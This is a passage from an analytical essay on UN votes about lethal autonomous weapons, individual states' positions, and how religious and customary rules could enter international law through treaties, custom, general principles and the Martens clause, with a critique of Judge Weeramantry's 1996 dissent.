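Arms exports track the votes much more closely. Of the world's ten largest arms exporters in 2020–24, as ranked by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the United States, Russia and Israel voted against the resolution and China abstained. Nine of the other 183 UN members, or 5 per cent, did either. The other six top exporters, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Britain and South Korea, neither opposed the resolution nor abstained. Burundi is an exception in the other direction, since it exports almost nothing.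 Exports of all weapons are also only a rough measure of who makes autonomous ones, and the largest exporters are mostly great powers, which dislike being bound on many subjects.

A single vote is not enough to separate all these influences, but several governments have changed their votes while their populations kept the same religion. The table combines lists of governments that voted against or abstained, taken from Computer Weekly for the 2023 committee vote, Human Rights Watch (2024) for the 2024 resolution, and the UN's record for 2025.

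| State | 2023 (committee) | 2024 (plenary) | 2025 (plenary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Against | Abstained | For |
| United States | For | For | Against |
| Israel | Abstained | Abstained | Against |
| Russia | Against | Against | Against |
| China, Iran, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |

India switched its vote from no to yes in two years without any change in Hindu teaching. The United States switched from yes to no after a change of president. Mali and Niger, both OIC members with overwhelmingly Muslim populations, voted against the resolution in committee in 2023, when both had military governments that were turning to Russia. The fact that no Muslim-majority state opposed it in 2025 was therefore specific to that year and is not evidence of a religious doctrine.

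These figures show that a country's main religion is a poor predictor of its vote. Religion may still have some influence, because a foreign ministry may have considered a religious argument but given another concern priority.

Overall support has barely changed. In the First Committee, where the Assembly's members debate disarmament before the plenary vote, 161 states voted for the resolution in 2024, 156 in 2025 (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*) and 163 in October 2026 (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

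### India and Pakistan

In 2021 India opposed any legally binding restrictions, as did the United States, Russia, Britain and Israel (Fortune, 2021). India (2025) explained its vote for the resolution four years later, thanking the sponsors for accommodating its concerns and calling the CCW the right forum for "striking a balance between military necessity and humanitarian imperatives".

The choice of forum probably explains much of the change. The 2024 resolution set up consultations outside the CCW, and no state has a veto in them. The 2025 text created no new consultations and sent the work back to the CCW in Geneva, where India can block any proposal. Its yes vote therefore doesn't mean it wants a treaty. In September 2026 a funder of the campaign against the weapons still named India as a key opponent of negotiations, along with the United States, Russia and Israel, according to The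 Express Tribune.

India's position on human rights is less consistent. It voted for the resolution on autonomous weapons, which affirms that international human rights law applies to them. In the same weeks, India (2025) explained its vote on a separate resolution about military AI by stating that it "does not accept obligations arising out of international human rights law in armed conflicts". It abstained on two paragraphs of that resolution but voted for the whole. The two positions are hard to reconcile, except that Assembly resolutions are not binding. Ten months later, the expert group's report kept only IHL, which suits India.

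The disagreement matters to the dead soldier's family because a government that rejects human rights obligations in war has to explain less about what happened at 14:26. IHL protected him once he surrendered, but human rights law also gives everyone a right to life and usually requires the state to investigate when its agents kill someone.

None of this reflects the Mahabharata, although the Indian Army is studying the epic through Project Udbhav. Indian diplomats could have taken the phrase "military necessity" from any IHL textbook, though it may remind a reader of Kautilya. The rules of dharmayuddha protect more people than IHL does, but the Indian government doesn't want human rights law to add to IHL.

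Pakistan has supported a ban on autonomous weapons for longer than any other state. It called for one at the UN Human Rights Council in 2013. A year later, The Verge's *Only five countries actually want to ban killer robots* named it as one of the five, with Egypt, Cuba, Ecuador and the Vatican. Pakistan remains among the most active delegations. By Automated Decision Research's count, only Russia and Austria spoke more often at the expert group's March 2026 session.

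Pakistan was calling for a ban about a decade before Majid, Muhammad and Rahmani, who all write there, published their work. Their presence makes Pakistan a likely candidate for a Muslim government that would base its position on Islamic law, but its delegates have mostly argued that machines lack compassion and that such weapons would start an arms race and make it easier to go to war. Pakistan also has an interest in a ban, because its main rival is much richer and would probably win that race. That interest would be enough to explain the policy, though it doesn't make the moral argument insincere.

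### China's definition

In a 2018 working paper for the CCW's experts, China listed five features of a lethal autonomous weapon. It is lethal, no human intervenes or has control throughout its task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills regardless of conditions or targets, and it learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations. In 2022 China used the same features to distinguish "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from acceptable ones, which people keep under their control and can suspend at any time.

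The munition in the test case has the first feature and arguably the second. It lacks the others because the commander could recall it, it searched for a particular kind of target, and it learned nothing in flight. It would therefore not count as a lethal autonomous weapon under the 2018 paper. A critic could argue that it may not be fully "acceptable" under the 2022 version, because nobody can suspend it during its final eight seconds. A ban on weapons with all five features would restrict China very little, because no army has much use for a weapon that it cannot stop and that kills regardless of the target.

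China also said in 2018 that it would support a ban on using such weapons, without mentioning their development. A state that promised not to use these weapons but was still allowed to build them could later change its mind. The Egyptian scholar al-Qaradawi also distinguished between developing and using nuclear arms, but the resemblance is surely accidental.

In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement did not cover other weapons. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, for a resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems that integrate AI. The United States voted against it despite the 2024 agreement, and Russia, France and Britain also voted against it.

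### Iran, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye

Iran's constitution requires all laws to conform to Islamic criteria, and Saudi Arabia's Basic Law names the Qur'an and the sunna as the country's constitution. Few governments have closer legal ties to Islamic law, yet both abstained on the resolution in all three years. Kazakhstan, whose constitution is secular, was one of its sponsors in 2025.

Iran and Saudi Arabia also abstained on the resolution about military AI, while China and Türkiye did not. This suggests that the Iranian and Saudi objections extend beyond autonomous weapons. The two governments may object to the mention of human rights law in both resolutions, or they may want to keep their options open. Iran could cite Twelver scholars such as Khalife and Esma'iltabar to support a yes vote, or Qur'an 8:60, on preparing force, to support a no vote, so its abstention cannot be traced to either.

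Türkiye belongs to NATO, has a secular constitution and has become a leading exporter of armed drones. Its drone exports seem the most likely reason for its caution. The Turkish public was among the most opposed to autonomous weapons in the 2020 Ipsos poll, and this gap between public opinion and the government's vote is also a reason not to assume that a government speaks for a religious community.

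### The six votes against

Russia has been the frankest opponent, arguing that existing law is enough. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, quotes a Russian diplomat who acknowledged in 2023 that many delegations put human control first, then said, "For the Russian Federation, the priorities are somewhat different." The paper also notes that China, Israel, Russia and the United States refused to sign a joint declaration on military AI in early 2026.

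The United States mostly agrees about existing law. Under a US Defense Department directive, weapons should let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An American lawyer could argue that the commander in the test case did so at 14:00, when he chose the area, the time limit and the type of target. Berman, who wants someone to be able to refuse each strike, would say that nobody exercised any judgment at 14:26.

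Israel is the only country with a Jewish majority, so there is only one government's vote to consider. It has long held that IHL is sufficient and that new rules should not prohibit weapons that might be more precise than soldiers. Rabbi Abraham would be comfortable with that position, but Nevins and Berman would not. Israel's vote is a poor guide to Jewish law, and would have been even if it had voted yes.

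Belarus and North Korea usually vote with Russia on disarmament. Burundi's vote is harder to explain, because the country also opposed the resolutions on military AI and on nuclear command, while most other African states supported the CCW process.

### Egypt, Sri Lanka and the African Group

Egypt has made one of the clearest moral statements by any government. After voting for the resolution in 2023, its representative said that no algorithm should fully control whether people are killed or hurt, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023). The representative added that an algorithm could never work out what is ethical, even if it could work out what international humanitarian law permits.

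Egypt's statement names no tradition, and a Muslim jurist or Kant might well say the same. A defender of the strike could argue that it met Egypt's standard, because the munition's software was not in *full* control. The commander had set its limits and could recall it. Egypt has signed the CCW but not ratified it, and Iran is not a party either, so neither can vote on the instrument to be developed under the CCW.

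The draft of the 2025 resolution published by the UN General Assembly lists 21 original sponsors. Eighteen are historically Christian countries, including Austria and Tonga. Kazakhstan and Sierra Leone have Muslim majorities, and Sri Lanka has a Buddhist majority. Austria leads the initiative and recruits sponsors largely from governments that already work with it on disarmament, many of them in Europe and Latin America, so the list does not show that Christians care more about the subject.

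The African Group, which speaks for the CCW's African parties, supported a legally binding instrument in March 2026. At the experts' last session, it called their draft "a sufficient foundation for negotiations". That was a judgement about the text, and Automated Decision Research reports no accompanying appeal to ubuntu. Speaking as a group also obscures dissent, since Burundi had voted against the General Assembly's resolution three months before the March statement.

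### What the same governments build and use

Human Rights Watch points out that many of the states that opposed the 2024 resolution or abstained have invested heavily in military AI. Israel makes the Harpy, which circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar and then dives at it. *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI* (Al Qubaisi, 2025) classes the Harpy and its successor, the Harop, as fully autonomous. Both look for radars rather than people, so most of the traditions would object to them much less than to the munition in the test case.

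Russia announced in 2014 that it would guard its ballistic missile bases with armed robots able to fire on intruders without human permission, according to The Verge. A UN panel reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted retreating fighters in Libya and could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that the drones had chosen their own targets in Libya. Manu forbids striking a man who is running away, so if they did, he would have condemned the attack however well the software worked.

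Some governments that support new rules, or have not opposed them, have also bought or developed these weapons. Azerbaijan, an OIC member that was on neither list in 2025, used Harops against Armenian forces in 2020. India used them against Pakistani air defences in May 2025, six months before its yes vote. South Korea, which has not opposed the resolutions either, developed the SGR-A1, a sentry gun for its border with the North. The gun can detect and track intruders by itself, but Al Qubaisi writes that a human reportedly has to authorize it to fire. So a government that votes yes may expect any future rule to permit the weapons it already has.

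### Who cites a tradition

The Holy See, the government of the Catholic Church, is the clearest case of a state arguing from its religion. It is a party to the CCW and appeals to human dignity in calling for a ban on autonomous weapons. Pope Francis told G7 leaders in 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. Catholicism is a Western tradition, and no Muslim, Hindu, Buddhist or Jewish body has a comparable seat at the CCW, because the Holy See is the only religious authority treated as a state.

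Governments can cite non-Western religion in arms control. In August 2005 Iran, which was suspected of trying to build nuclear weapons, told the IAEA that Khamenei had issued a fatwa against them, and it has repeated this many times since. No government seems to have made a similar statement about autonomous weapons. Perhaps none has needed to, since countries don't face sanctions for building them.

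Religious organizations cite their traditions more freely than governments do. Soka Gakkai, the Japanese lay Buddhist movement, belongs to the Stop Killer Robots coalition and has consultative status at the UN, which lets it submit statements and attend some meetings. In 2014 the Dutch peace organization PAX, which has Catholic roots, gathered religious leaders' signatures for an interfaith declaration that called robotic warfare an affront to human dignity and the sacredness of life. Neither group uses arguments specific to one tradition, such as the Vinaya's rule on pits or the Islamic duty to grant quarter. These groups have no vote, and nothing in the November 2026 mandate shows that they changed it.

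Researchers in the region often leave religion out as well. Al Qubaisi, writing for a think tank in Abu Dhabi, bases her argument on IHL, accountability and the danger of an arms race, much as a European researcher would.

Diplomats have a reason not to mention religion, even if it influences them, because a delegate who quotes the Qur'an to 128 governments is relying on a premise most of them do not share. Their silence is therefore weak evidence that a tradition has no influence. The changes in India's and America's votes are stronger evidence of this, because India's followed a change of forum and America's followed a change of president.

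## How a religious or customary rule can enter international law

A religious rule can become international law even if no diplomat names the religion. It can enter through any of the kinds of law listed in Article 38 of the statute of the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states: treaties, custom and general principles. It may also enter through the Martens clause, a provision in the law of war. Each route requires different evidence, and the age or holiness of a text is not enough for any of them.

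### Treaties

States can put almost any rule in a treaty without having to prove where it came from. Manu forbade poisoned arrows, and Maliki jurists objected to them. The Hague Regulations of 1907 also forbid poison, but that ban binds states because they accepted it. A treaty could likewise require somebody to watch for surrenders during any attack on people. That would meet much of the Islamic objection based on quarter without mentioning aman.

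Treaties occasionally mention religion in their preambles. The preamble to the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons recognizes the efforts of religious leaders, but none of the treaty's prohibitions refers to religion. The treaty does not bind any nuclear-armed state because none has joined it.

States also control what a treaty's words mean. In its opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice (1996) rejected an argument that the ban on poison covers them, because states had understood the ban to cover weapons whose main or only effect is to poison or asphyxiate. If a treaty includes the term "human control", states may likewise come to read it as requiring only a time limit and a recall button.

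A treaty can create a religious duty as well as a legal one for a Muslim government, as Muhammad and Rahmani argued about the Geneva Conventions. Muhammadin adds the condition in *Islamic Laws of War and International Humanitarian Law* that the agreement must not contradict Islamic law.

### Custom

A rule becomes part of customary international law when states generally follow it and believe that the law requires them to, a belief called *opinio juris*. The International Law Commission (ILC), a UN body of legal experts, explains how to identify such rules in its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018). Unlike Nuer or Somali custom, customary international law is created by states, with some help from international organizations, so an armed group that faithfully follows siyar contributes nothing to it. A state that refrains from an act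 for religious reasons contributes little, unless it also believes that international law obliges it to refrain.

The nuclear case shows how hard it is to prove that a customary rule exists. Some governments argued that a customary ban had formed because nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Others replied that they had relied on nuclear deterrence throughout that period and had never needed to use the weapons. The International Court of Justice found that states were too divided for it to infer a shared belief in a legal duty. It also examined the General Assembly's resolutions against nuclear weapons, several of which had drawn many negative votes and abstentions. In 1961 the Assembly had argued from general rules that using these weapons was illegal, and the judges noted that it would not have needed to do so if a specific rule had already existed.

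A customary ban on autonomous weapons would be harder to prove, because armies have already used some of them. The Assembly's resolution of December 2025 refers to "future negotiations", which suggests that its supporters do not think a specific rule exists yet. If one formed, a state that had objected persistently from the start could claim an exemption, and Russia has objected for years. Custom already forbids attacks on people who surrender, so it protected the soldier at 14:26, but it has no specific rule on whether the commander could release a munition that might not recognize his surrender.

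### General principles and "civilized nations"

Article 38 refers to "the general principles of law recognized by civilized nations", a phrase that dates from 1920, when European empires ruled much of the world. Members of the International Law Commission agreed that the term is anachronistic and should no longer be used. The Commission's *Daily Bulletin* (2026) reports that they adopted twelve draft conclusions on general principles of law in April 2026. The text, in the Commission's *General principles of law* (2025), requires recognition by "the community of nations" instead. In comments published by the United Nations, Brazil welcomed the end of the old phrase but objected that the new one could let international organizations help create these principles. The court's statute still contains the old phrase.

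*General principles of law* (Oyarzábal 2025), a statement by the chair of the drafting committee, explains a two-step test. Lawyers first survey the world's legal systems, as widely and representatively as possible, for a common principle. They then ask whether that principle could work between states. The views of non-governmental organizations provide context but do not count as recognition, so Soka Gakkai's statement on autonomous weapons would carry little weight.

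Religious law matters under this test where it is also national law. Saudi and Iranian courts apply Islamic law, but no state tries its soldiers under the Buddhist rule on pits. One principle that might pass is that someone who sets a dangerous thing in motion must answer for the harm it causes. The Mejelle's rule on pits and the Mishnah's rules on fire are versions of this principle, and modern negligence law often reaches similar results. But legal systems disagree about how much fault to require, and lawyers mainly turn to general principles when treaties and custom leave a matter unresolved.

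A principle that a human must decide on each killing is less likely to enter international law, because few national legal systems contain anything like it. European data protection law gives people a qualified right not to be subject to purely automated decisions, but this is a privacy rule from only one region.

The ILC also accepts that general principles may form within the international legal system itself. Bjorge, in *General principles of law formed within the international legal system*, calls the controversy over this idea inordinate. The UAE Mission to the UN complained that such principles are hard to distinguish from custom. The complaint seems fair, since an advocate who could not prove a custom might call it a general principle instead and avoid having to show what states do.

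### The Martens clause

At the Hague peace conference of 1899, delegates could not agree on the status of people who resist an occupying army. They adopted a clause, named after the Russian delegate Fyodor Martens, that kept everyone under the protection of international law in cases the treaty did not cover. The clause based this protection on the usages of "civilized peoples", the laws of humanity and the public conscience. The 1977 version drops the word "civilized" and expressly covers both combatants and civilians. The CCW's preamble also contains a version, so the clause would form part of the background to any new instrument on autonomous weapons.

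Lawyers disagree about the legal effect of the Martens Clause. On a cautious reading, it confirms that custom still applies where treaties are silent. Others use its principles of humanity and public conscience to interpret unclear rules, and a few think these principles can make a weapon unlawful by themselves. A religious argument could influence a case under the second view, but could decide one only under the third. The International Court of Justice praised the clause as "an effective means of addressing the rapid evolution of military technology", but used it only to confirm that humanitarian law applies to nuclear weapons.

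### What Weeramantry cited and inferred

The General Assembly had asked the court whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Weeramantry (1996), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Weeramantry*, answered that it never does. A few pages of this long opinion describe how different cultures have limited war.

The Hindu examples are the most detailed. In the Ramayana, Rama's half-brother Lakshmana obtains a weapon that could destroy the enemy's entire race, and Rama forbids him to use it, even though the enemy is fighting an unjust war. In the Mahabharata, Arjuna does not use a similar weapon because the fighting is restricted to ordinary weapons. Weeramantry adds Manu's rules on arrows and the Greek envoy Megasthenes's report that Indian armies left farmers to work their land beside a battle.

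His examples from Islamic law are the protection of noncombatants, the duty to feed captives, and a rule that a captive's will must reach his own side. He cites studies of African peoples who banned particular weapons and had systems of compensation. He describes Buddhism as totally pacifist. He also includes Deuteronomy's ban on felling fruit trees and the Church's ban on the crossbow. He lists Chinese tradition but cites no Chinese texts.

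Weeramantry thought these traditions showed that humanitarian law was not a nineteenth-century invention that states could lightly override. He did not claim that Rama's decision bound the nuclear powers. His legal argument relied on the Martens clause, and he reasoned that because states accept the clause, general principles apply even to a weapon that no treaty names. He imagined a new ray that burned every living thing within 100 miles, and said it would be ridiculous to wait for a treaty before calling it illegal. He cited General Assembly resolutions and more than three million signatures, most of them from Japan, as evidence of public conscience. He then compared the principles with the known effects of nuclear explosions and concluded that no use of nuclear weapons could comply with them.

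Another judge also looked to ancient texts. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen* (1996) opens with the lines from the Gita that the leader of the scientific team recalled at the first nuclear test.

Weeramantry's choice of examples was one-sided. He took most of the Hindu material, and the claim that Islamic law forbade poisoned arrows, from books and essays by one Indian jurist, Nagendra Singh. Al-Shaybani, however, permitted such arrows. Weeramantry leaves out that the chapter of Deuteronomy protecting fruit trees also contains an order to kill the men of a conquered city, and that the Church banned the crossbow only against Christians. He mentions the weapon that Arjuna held back but not the ones that Ashwatthama released. These omissions weaken his claim that the traditions agree, though they do not make him wrong about nuclear weapons.

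### Why the court did not rest on it

The majority did not discuss the epics and had little reason to, because Weeramantry's history supported a point that nobody in the case denied. No state before the International Court of Justice claimed to be free to use nuclear weapons without regard to humanitarian law, and Russia, Britain and the United States expressly accepted that this law applied.

The states disagreed about whether any nuclear attack could comply with humanitarian law. Britain suggested that a small weapon might, if a state used it against warships on the high seas or troops in a thinly populated area. The judges replied that no government had said precisely what circumstances would justify such an attack, or whether it would tend to escalate. They found nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with humanitarian law but could not be certain that every use would break it. They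 reached no conclusion on whether a state could lawfully use them when its survival was at stake, citing self-defence and the practice of deterrence. The vote on that paragraph of the opinion was seven to seven, and the president's casting vote carried it. Weeramantry voted against it because he wanted no exception.

### What a case against autonomous weapons would need

An advocate who copied Weeramantry's argument would have the same problem. Governments already accept that IHL governs autonomous weapons and protects soldiers who surrender, so quoting the Qur'an and Manu on those points would achieve nothing. The advocate would have to show that the traditions support something states dispute, such as a duty to have a person watch each attack on a human being and be able to stop it. Berman's argument about refusal supports such a duty, but most classical jurists allowed a mangonel's crew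 to attack people they could not see.

Autonomous weapons also vary more than nuclear weapons do. Weeramantry could argue from what every nuclear explosion does, but autonomous weapons range from those that hunt radars to the munition in the test case. The argument would have to concern a narrower class, perhaps weapons that attack people while nobody is watching. Weeramantry compared a nuclear power that pleads "collateral damage" to a man who drives through a crowded market at 150 kilometres an hour and says he did not mean to kill anyone in particular. The commander in the test case is more like someone who drives at night knowing that one headlight is broken, since a death was a known risk but far from certain.

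Weeramantry also had better evidence of public conscience than opponents of autonomous weapons have. He could cite decades of UN General Assembly resolutions, as well as treaties that kept nuclear weapons out of whole regions. They have a few resolutions that call for more talks, and some polls that are getting old.

The law on surrender has become firmer since 1996. In 2022 the International Law Commission listed the basic rules of international humanitarian law among peremptory norms, which states cannot set aside by agreement (Škiljan 2026, *30 Years of the Nuclear Weapons Advisory Opinion*). If the ban on attacking people who surrender is one of those rules, no treaty could authorize using a weapon to attack them. The listing does not settle how much risk of breaking the ban a commander may take.

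The Ramayana passage may suit the test case better than it suited the nuclear one. In the Sanskrit, Rama also tells Lakshmana not to kill an enemy who is not fighting, is hiding or running away, or comes with joined palms to ask for refuge. An advocate who quoted it would also need to quote Kautilya on siege fires and explain why Rama is the better guide. The General Assembly could then ask for another advisory opinion, though the opinion would not be binding.

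### Do siyar and IHL really converge?

In a Lieber Institute post, Al-Dawoody calls distinction, proportionality and precaution innate to human civilizations. He wants scholars to find equivalents of these principles in each tradition, so that fighters see IHL as globally owned and comply with it more often. The workshop in Pakistan gives this some support, but it is evidence only of what religious scholars say.

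*Exploring foundational convergence* (2021), a study of al-Shaybani's *Longer Book*, also finds deep similarities but gives a secular explanation. Commanders everywhere want their own soldiers to survive capture, so they treat enemy prisoners decently and hope for the same in return. In the study's view, comparing foundations is better than comparing specific rules, which can mislead.

That explanation is plausible, but it implies weaker protection for soldiers who face autonomous weapons. An army that sends machines has fewer soldiers who might be captured, so it gains less from sparing enemy soldiers. Comparing only foundational principles also leaves out the questions that decide the test case. Jurists who all wanted to protect the innocent still disagreed about night attacks and the use of fire.

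The political scientist Nesrine Badawi is the best-known critic of convergence. According to Muhammadin, she argues that even respected modern jurists such as Wahbah al-Zuhayli are too quick to compromise Islamic standards in order to prove that Islam conforms to international ones. Her book *Islamic Jurisprudence on the Regulation of Armed Conflict* (2019) studies the classical rules in their historical context. Militants and the Muslim scholars who denounce them both claim to follow the original sources, so a few favorable quotations are not enough to show which side is right.

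There is good evidence that the classical rules served purposes that IHL does not share. Fadel describes Qur'anic verses that authorize war against Christians and Jews until they pay a poll tax, and that reserve a fifth of the booty for the treasury. A Muslim who accidentally killed someone from a people at war with the Muslims owed God a penance but owed the victim's family nothing. Yet Fadel defends siyar as international law against scholars who consider it a branch of Muslim domestic law. He points out that the jurists clearly separated rules based on Islam's own sources from rules based on agreements with non-Muslims.

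A rule's original purpose may not matter much in a familiar case. A jurist who spares women because they are useful captives and one who spares them because they do not fight will both condemn a massacre. But qiyas, or reasoning by analogy, extends a ruling to new cases that share its cause, so the two jurists will disagree in new cases. Badawi's objection is therefore especially strong for autonomous weapons, because every ruling on them has to be an extension of an older one. The objection also applies to Europe, where the Church banned crossbows to protect Christians from one another.

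Muhammadin, who has attended ICRC meetings on Islamic law in Aceh and Geneva, says they always end positively, even though he sees a shortage of detailed Islamic rulings. For example, Abdullah Azzam, a leading jihadist writer, permitted bombs and missiles by analogy but did not discuss how to limit harm to bystanders. Muhammadin suggests that Muslim jurists fill such gaps by borrowing from IHL wherever it does not contradict Islamic law. He still expects fighters to obey rules they regard as religious more readily than IHL alone.

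A negotiator may take one good rule from a tradition and ignore the rest, because states create the law by agreeing to it. But a judge who cites a tradition as evidence of existing law also has to consider passages that contradict the rule. Weeramantry was a judge, so his omissions matter more than a diplomat's would.

### Rules the traditions could add

If scholars look only for passages that match IHL, they will find only support for rules that states have already written. For example, aman, Manu's rule on joined palms and Kautilya's advice on storming a fort all support the duty to spare a soldier who surrenders. Citing them may persuade some fighters, but IHL already protected the man at 14:26.

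Bartles-Smith, writing for the ICRC, replies that learning from other cultures also means examining where they differ. Buddhists, for instance, speak of *abhayadana*, the gift of fearlessness, and take seriously what constant fear does to people. IHL forbids violence whose main purpose is to terrorize civilians, but has no clear rule on fear caused as a by-product of military operations. A treaty could limit how long a munition may circle over a village. Such a limit would have made no difference in the test case, because the villagers had left, but it would matter in most wars.

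Compensation without proof of fault is a stronger candidate. Under IHL a state owes compensation if it breaks the rules, and it is disputed whether the commander broke any. Islamic law, Somali custom and Nuer custom all make a group pay for some deaths that nobody intended. A treaty could likewise require a state to pay the family whenever its autonomous weapon kills someone who was protected from attack. The Space Liability Convention of 1972 is a precedent, since it makes a state absolutely liable when its space object causes damage on the ground.

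Such a rule would depart from classical diya, which did not cover many enemies, so its supporters should present it as a new rule modeled on an Islamic one. A rich army might treat the payments as a running cost. Negotiators could reduce that risk by requiring the state to investigate each death and tell the family what it found.
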